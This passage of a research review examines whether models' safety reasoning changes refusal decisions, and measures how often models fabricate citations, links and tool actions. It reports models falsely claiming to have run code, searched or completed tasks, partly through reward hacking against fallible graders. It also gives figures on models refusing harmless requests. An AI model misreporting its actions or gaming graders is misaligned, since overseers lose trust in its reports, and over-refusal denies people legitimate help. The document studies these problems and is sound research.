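Being able to predict a decision early doesn't prove that the later reasoning has no effect. Many requests are obviously harmful or harmless, and a good prediction is then unsurprising, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested how much the outcome could still change. They cut each reasoning trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of the answers from a given cut are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is:

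4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they are all the same. After 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. If every trace were equally uncertain, about 95% of the answers would be the same. So the last four fifths of the reasoning rarely changed the decision. The first fifth could still have mattered, although the probe suggests that much of the decision was in place even earlier.

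In the most direct test, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 without, then compared the majority decisions. Depending on the model and the type of request, 70–97% of the decisions stayed the same. Reasoning didn't improve any model's decisions on both harmful and harmless requests. It made Qwen, Olmo and Phi more likely to comply with both, and GPT-OSS more likely to refuse both.

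The traces often look as if the model is weighing its options. To see whether this affected the outcome, the researchers had three frontier models label each sentence of the reasoning for 500 requests as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces changed direction at least once. For each change, the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. For example, if refusals rose from 30% before a turn toward refusal to 80% after it, the passage moved the decision 50 percentage points in that direction.

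Between 71% and 92% of changes of direction had no statistically significant effect on the decision, and about three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. But of the passages that had a significant effect, 87–98% moved the decision in the direction they suggested. Written deliberation can therefore influence a safety decision, although in these models it usually had no measurable effect.

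### Adding more safety reasoning

Ri and colleagues also tested methods that add safety reasoning, and these tests are the closest evidence on whether a written risk analysis helps. One method, SafePath, starts the model's reasoning with a short safety reminder. The table shows how often each model refused requests before and after adding the reminder, and the resulting gap.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Gap (points) |
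|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1 → 31.8 | 6.0 → 13.5 | 7.1 → 18.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4 → 69.3 | 21.2 → 49.1 | 8.2 → 20.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7 → 68.1 | 38.5 → 71.9 | 14.2 → −3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5 → 77.5 | 44.9 → 48.8 | 28.6 → 28.7 |

Every model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, so Ri and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly reduce one error by increasing the other. The gap between the two refusal rates shows that Qwen and Olmo became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though they also refused many more harmless requests. GPT-OSS was about as good at this as before. Phi became worse, and ended up refusing harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones.

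Another method, R1-ACT, trains a model on reasoning that includes an explicit step for assessing harm. This is almost exactly a written risk analysis, and it did badly. Three of the four models complied with more harmful requests than before, and all four refused more harmless ones. Qwen was the exception on harmful requests, refusing 43.0%, but it also refused 37.8% of harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates narrowed in all four models, falling from 7.1 to 5.2 points in Qwen. The training examples may have been a poor fit for these models, so the result doesn't show that every harm-assessment step would fail.

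RAPO, which rewards models for matching the amount of safety analysis to the level of risk, widened the gap to 30.3 points for Qwen and 32.4 for Olmo, the largest improvement for each model. But it made Phi and GPT-OSS refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Training on safety reasoning can therefore help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the same method may make another model worse at it.

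These results cover only the choice between refusing and complying, in open models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. Larger models may use their reasoning more, and an agent working out the consequences of several steps may need reasoning more than a chatbot recognising a forbidden topic.

### Reasoning from a supplied policy

A defender of deliberative alignment could reply that the method doesn't rely on the model's own judgement of risk, because the reasoning draws on a policy that somebody else wrote. This reply is good but limited. Suppose a company lets its agent send customer records to one auditing firm but not to another. A model can't work out this rule by thinking about the dangers of sharing data. If the rule is in its context, the model has outside information that bears on the right decision, so the data processing inequality doesn't rule out an improvement.

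The reply is strongest when the policy is in the model's context as it decides. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the policy during training and later has to recall it. Its account of the policy is then a self-generated signal, like any other recalled fact, and may be incomplete or wrong. If the company changes the rule about auditors, a model that relies on memory will keep applying the old one until somebody retrains it or supplies the new text.

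Ri and colleagues did not test OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The most similar method they tested was STAR-1, which trains a model on about 1,000 examples of policy-based safety reasoning. It widened Qwen's gap from 7.1 to 13.5 points but narrowed GPT-OSS's from 28.6 to 13.5, mainly because GPT-OSS's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 73.5% to 28.3%. These results are weak evidence about deliberative alignment, which also uses reinforcement learning.

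Changing the policy would show whether a model uses it. If the rule in the context now permits the second auditor and forbids the first, the agent's decisions should switch. If they stay the same while the written reasoning quotes the new rule, the reasoning isn't guiding the decisions. Comparing decisions with and without written reasoning, while keeping the policy in place, would show how much the reasoning adds to the effect of the rule alone.

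A policy can't supply the facts of a case, even if the model follows it perfectly. A rule may require a building permit to stay open until the fire inspectors have returned, but the agent must check the inspection record to find out whether they have.

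## How often do models cite sources that do not exist or report lookups they never made?

Models do both regularly, but the rates depend heavily on what researchers count. When ten small and mid-sized models cited academic papers without a search tool, 9–24% of each model's citations matched no known paper, even under a lenient rule. When ten models with web search cited links, 3–13% of the links seem never to have existed. In published papers and preprints, where people choose most of the references, the rate was below 0.5% in three of four large collections. There is much less data on invented actions, and most of it comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

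### How a model writes a reference

A model citing from memory has no catalogue record to copy, so the author, title and year it gives may not belong together. It writes the reference one token at a time, and each part only has to fit the parts before it. For example, it could cite page 88 of *Libraries of the Upper Valley* (1968) as the source of a date because the title, year and page are all plausible for a local history. Nothing in the process checks that such a book exists.

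Models can often reproduce the reference for a famous paper, because many training texts repeat it in full. For a less familiar paper, a model may recall the title and guess the rest. Suppose it gets the title right 95% of the time, the authors 90%, the year 90% and the identification number 80%, and these errors are independent. The chance that the whole reference is right is then:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.62

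A wrong identification number can seem right even to someone who looks it up. The site arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, numbers them in sequence, so an invented number in the right format often leads to a real paper about something else.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 100 fabricated citations by what was wrong with them. The citations came from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

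| Main problem | Share of the 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66% | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", in a journal volume that doesn't contain it |
| Partly corrupted | 27% | A real paper with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference and year |
| Another work's identifier | 4% | A paper on few-shot learning whose preprint number leads to a different paper |
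| Placeholder | 2% | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Semantic (a plausible title that doesn't exist) | 1% | A title that fits the work of a real researcher, Neel Nanda |

The table shows shares of the fabricated citations, not of all citations. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, compiled the list by scanning 4,841 accepted papers with its software and then having staff check each suspicious reference. A real title with one wrong author is easier to miss than a title that doesn't exist, so partly corrupted references may be more common than the table suggests.

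Ansari sorted the citations alone, and the categories overlap. Ansari gave every citation a main category and a second one, so the paper's finding that all 100 combined several kinds of error follows from the method. Counting both categories does show that citations often carried another work's identifier. This was the main category for 4 citations and the second for 29, for a total of 33.

Some false references may be copies of older ones. One of the 100 was a supposed 2022 paper on estimating depth from images. It had already appeared in an early version of another preprint, and later versions corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference from that preprint, although an author could also have copied it by hand.

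### Citing papers from memory

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models without web search, leaving out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning. It asked them for papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and repeated each request three times. The models produced 69,557 citations.

A program looked up each citation in three databases of academic papers and scored the best match:

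score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

A citation needed a score of 80 to count as real under the strict rule and 65 under the lenient rule. The table shows the share of each model's citations that failed.

| Model | Strict rule (%) | Lenient rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
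| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2 | 23.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3 | 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8 | 22.8 |

Across all ten models, 41.7% of citations failed the strict rule and 17.4% failed the lenient one. The lenient rule is probably better at identifying papers that exist. Another model searched the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. It found 8 real papers among 75 citations that failed both rules.

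Neither rule shows that the whole reference is correct. A citation with the right title and year scores 80 even if every author is wrong. An invented citation can also score 50 by accident, if its year matches a real paper's and half of the distinct words across the two titles appear in both. Naser classifies such a citation as a corrupted version of the real paper.

This affects Naser's conclusion that models mostly distort real papers instead of inventing new ones. Only 6.0% of the citations that failed the strict rule scored below 30, Naser's threshold for an outright fabrication. Ansari, who judged each reference by hand, classed 66% as wholly invented. The two studies examined different citations, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from their definitions.

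The totals also seem to include citations that didn't come from memory. In part of the study, models chose papers from a list in the prompt and were told not to add others. This would explain why the rates for requests that relied on memory were higher than the overall 41.7%. Under the strict rule, 55.0% of citations failed when the prompt asked for the most important papers on a topic, and 74.1% failed when it asked for recent advances. Naser attributes this gap to the training data, which contains fewer mentions of recent papers.

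Differences between fields fit the same explanation. The strict failure rate was 26.6% in AI, where researchers publish much of their work openly online, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser also cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

The study's claim that models fabricate citations only when asked for them has weaker support. Models produced no citations in 3,030 responses, but the prompts told them not to cite, so the result shows only that they followed the instruction.

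Repeating a request or sending it to several models can help identify invented references. Citations that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. Titles that only one model gave matched 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for those given by three or more models. The supplied lists may have inflated these figures, since models choosing from the same list would agree on real papers. Keeping only repeated citations would also discard many real but obscure papers.

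Source-aware training is meant to make citation from memory more reliable. Developers attach an identifier to each training document, then train the model to give the identifier along with a fact from that document. This could tie a fact to a particular source, which ordinary training does not do explicitly. But the model still has to recall the identifier, and it can recall it wrongly, just as it can a fact. It also cannot learn identifiers for documents outside its training data.

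### Links from models that can search

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that models with search tools cite web addresses that seem never to have existed, even though they can copy the addresses of pages they find. The paper analysed the answers that ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave to 100 research questions. Its abstract reports 53,090 links in total, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269.

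They checked each link in up to three steps:

1. Request the page. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, count the link as dead. (They made an exception for an error that usually means the site is blocking automated visitors.)
2. Look up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.
3. If the archive has a copy, conclude that the page once existed. If it has none, count the link as fabricated.

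The share of fabricated links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. This mode cited an average of 113 links per question, about 15 of them fabricated. Only 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's deep research mode were fabricated, so searching in many steps doesn't have to produce a high rate. Another 6.6% of its links led to pages that had since disappeared.

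The archive is incomplete, so some links classed as fabricated may once have worked. Counting those links would make the rates too high, although Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. A model could also find a real page but copy its address incorrectly, which would usually produce a dead link with no archived copy. A link classed as fabricated therefore doesn't prove that the model skipped the search.

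The dead links from four of OpenAI's search models were more suspicious because none had an archived copy. Real search results usually include a few pages that have since disappeared, so these models may have written some addresses without copying them from results. The evidence is limited because each model had only about 18 to 35 dead links.

The researchers also tested three newer models, which produced 168,021 links in response to expert questions from 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include pages that once existed, so they are not fabrication rates. For Claude, the share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

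### References in published papers

People can remove a false reference before they publish. To see how many remain, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. (This team is not the one that varied the length of models' reasoning.)

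The researchers searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. They used GPT-4o-mini to exclude non-academic sources and to correct titles that their software had extracted badly. They then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

A real title can fail to match if it has a typing error or comes from an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label individual references as fabricated. They measured how many titles failed to match before language models became widespread, and attributed only the increase since then to fabrication. By August 2025, this increase had reached the following shares of all references:

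- arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science): 0.39%
- bioRxiv (biology): 0.21%
- SSRN (social science, law and humanities): 1.91%
- PubMed Central: 0.27%

If these trends continued to the end of 2025, the four collections would have gained 146,932 fabricated references that year. The method checks only whether each title exists, so it misses most references that give a real title with the wrong authors or journal.

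The pattern suggests that language models are a major cause of the increase in unmatched titles, though there could be others. On arXiv, papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, and the same was true of fields, with a correlation of 0.44. Most of the affected papers contained a small share of false references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accepted some suggestions without checking them.

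Existing review processes removed few of these references. An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published version.

The studies can't be ranked by their percentages, because each divides by something different:

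| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | Citations with no close match in three databases | All citations by ten models without search | 9.3–23.8% (lenient), 11.4–56.8% (strict) |
| Rao and colleagues | Dead links with no archived copy | All links cited by ten models with search | 3.0–13.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Increase in titles with no match | All references in papers, August 2025 | 0.21–1.91% |
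| Ansari, using GPTZero's list | Papers with at least one fabricated citation | 4,841 NeurIPS papers | 1.1% |

Invented references can be rare in published papers even if they are common in model output. For example, if models invent 17.4% of the references they suggest and authors don't remove any of the invented ones, an archive that gets about 2.2% of its references from models would have about 0.39% of its references invented.

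### Actions that never took place

A model can generate a report of an action just as it generates a reference, so it can write "I searched the town's records and found 1911" without searching anything. Simulated search produces similar text on purpose, but here the user believes the lookup was real.

The research group Transluce reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code when it had no tool to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's tests of its models, reports that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. The card suggests that reinforcement learning can encourage this behaviour, because a model may earn a high reward by tricking a fallible grader.

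OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks with something essential missing or broken. It counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The table shows the share of deceptive responses.

| Test | o3 (%) | GPT-5 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The browsing tool doesn't work | 61 | 11 |
| A coding task has an obstacle the model can't remove | 47 | 17 |
| The image that the question asks about is missing | 87 | 9 |

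These are shares of responses in tests designed to provoke false claims, so they don't show how often users encounter such claims. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 Thinking on similar tasks and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. Its improvement may be smaller when a tool fails in a way the training didn't include.

The next version, GPT-5.1, had a new form of the problem. It used its browser as a calculator "while behaving as if it had searched", according to an OpenAI explanation quoted by the forum user Jayjader. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and this behaviour accounted for most of the model's deception at release. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for it called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

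### Checks on references and tool use

A reference check has to establish that one real work matches all the details in the citation. Opening the link or identifier isn't enough, because 33 of Ansari's 100 citations carried an identifier that belonged to another work. The checker also has to compare the title, authors, journal and year with the record that the identifier leads to. In Ansari's table, the link for the few-shot learning paper works, and only this comparison reveals the error.

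Automatic checks produce many false alarms when most references are real. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the first database search left 4.9% of references unmatched. If 0.4% of all references were fabricated, at most one in twelve of the unmatched ones would be. Cleaning the titles and excluding non-academic sources reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, which would raise that maximum to about one in four. Someone still has to check the flagged references before accusing an author of inventing them.

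The databases can contain false references too. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries on Google Scholar that exist only because other papers cite them. Their method accepted a title if several papers had consistently cited it, so a false reference that spread widely enough would pass. It is safer to look for the work itself or a record from its publisher.

The wording of a reference can help readers decide which citations to check first. Naser trained a classifier on features of the text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name. It separated matched from unmatched citations with an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on average for models it hadn't seen in training. Only 5% of unmatched citations used "et al.", compared with 22% of matched ones. A classifier like this can't confirm that a paper exists, and newer models may not leave the same traces.

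Models can use such checks to correct themselves. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them revise their answers to 435 expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models received outside information about whether each page existed, unlike a model that rereads its own answer.

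The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the final rates of dead links were probably one to two percentage points higher than reported. To benefit from the tool, the models also had to act on its results. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead.

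Checking a claimed action requires the tool log, which is the record that the surrounding software keeps of each tool call and its result. Suppose a model writes, "I checked the town council's website, which says the library opened in 1911." The log might contain:

- no call to the browser, which means that the model invented the lookup
- a call that returned an error, as in OpenAI's test with a broken browser
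- a call that only did arithmetic, as with GPT-5.1
- a call that returned the council's page, which gives the year as 1913

A program that only checks whether the model used its browser would catch the missing call but accept the other three. To catch those, it has to compare the model's claim with the content of the call and its result. The log must also come from the software, because a list of searches written by the model is another self-generated signal.

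If the log shows that the browser returned the council's page, and the page gives 1911, the lookup was real and the citation is correct, though the log can't show whether the model had already settled on 1911 before it opened the page.
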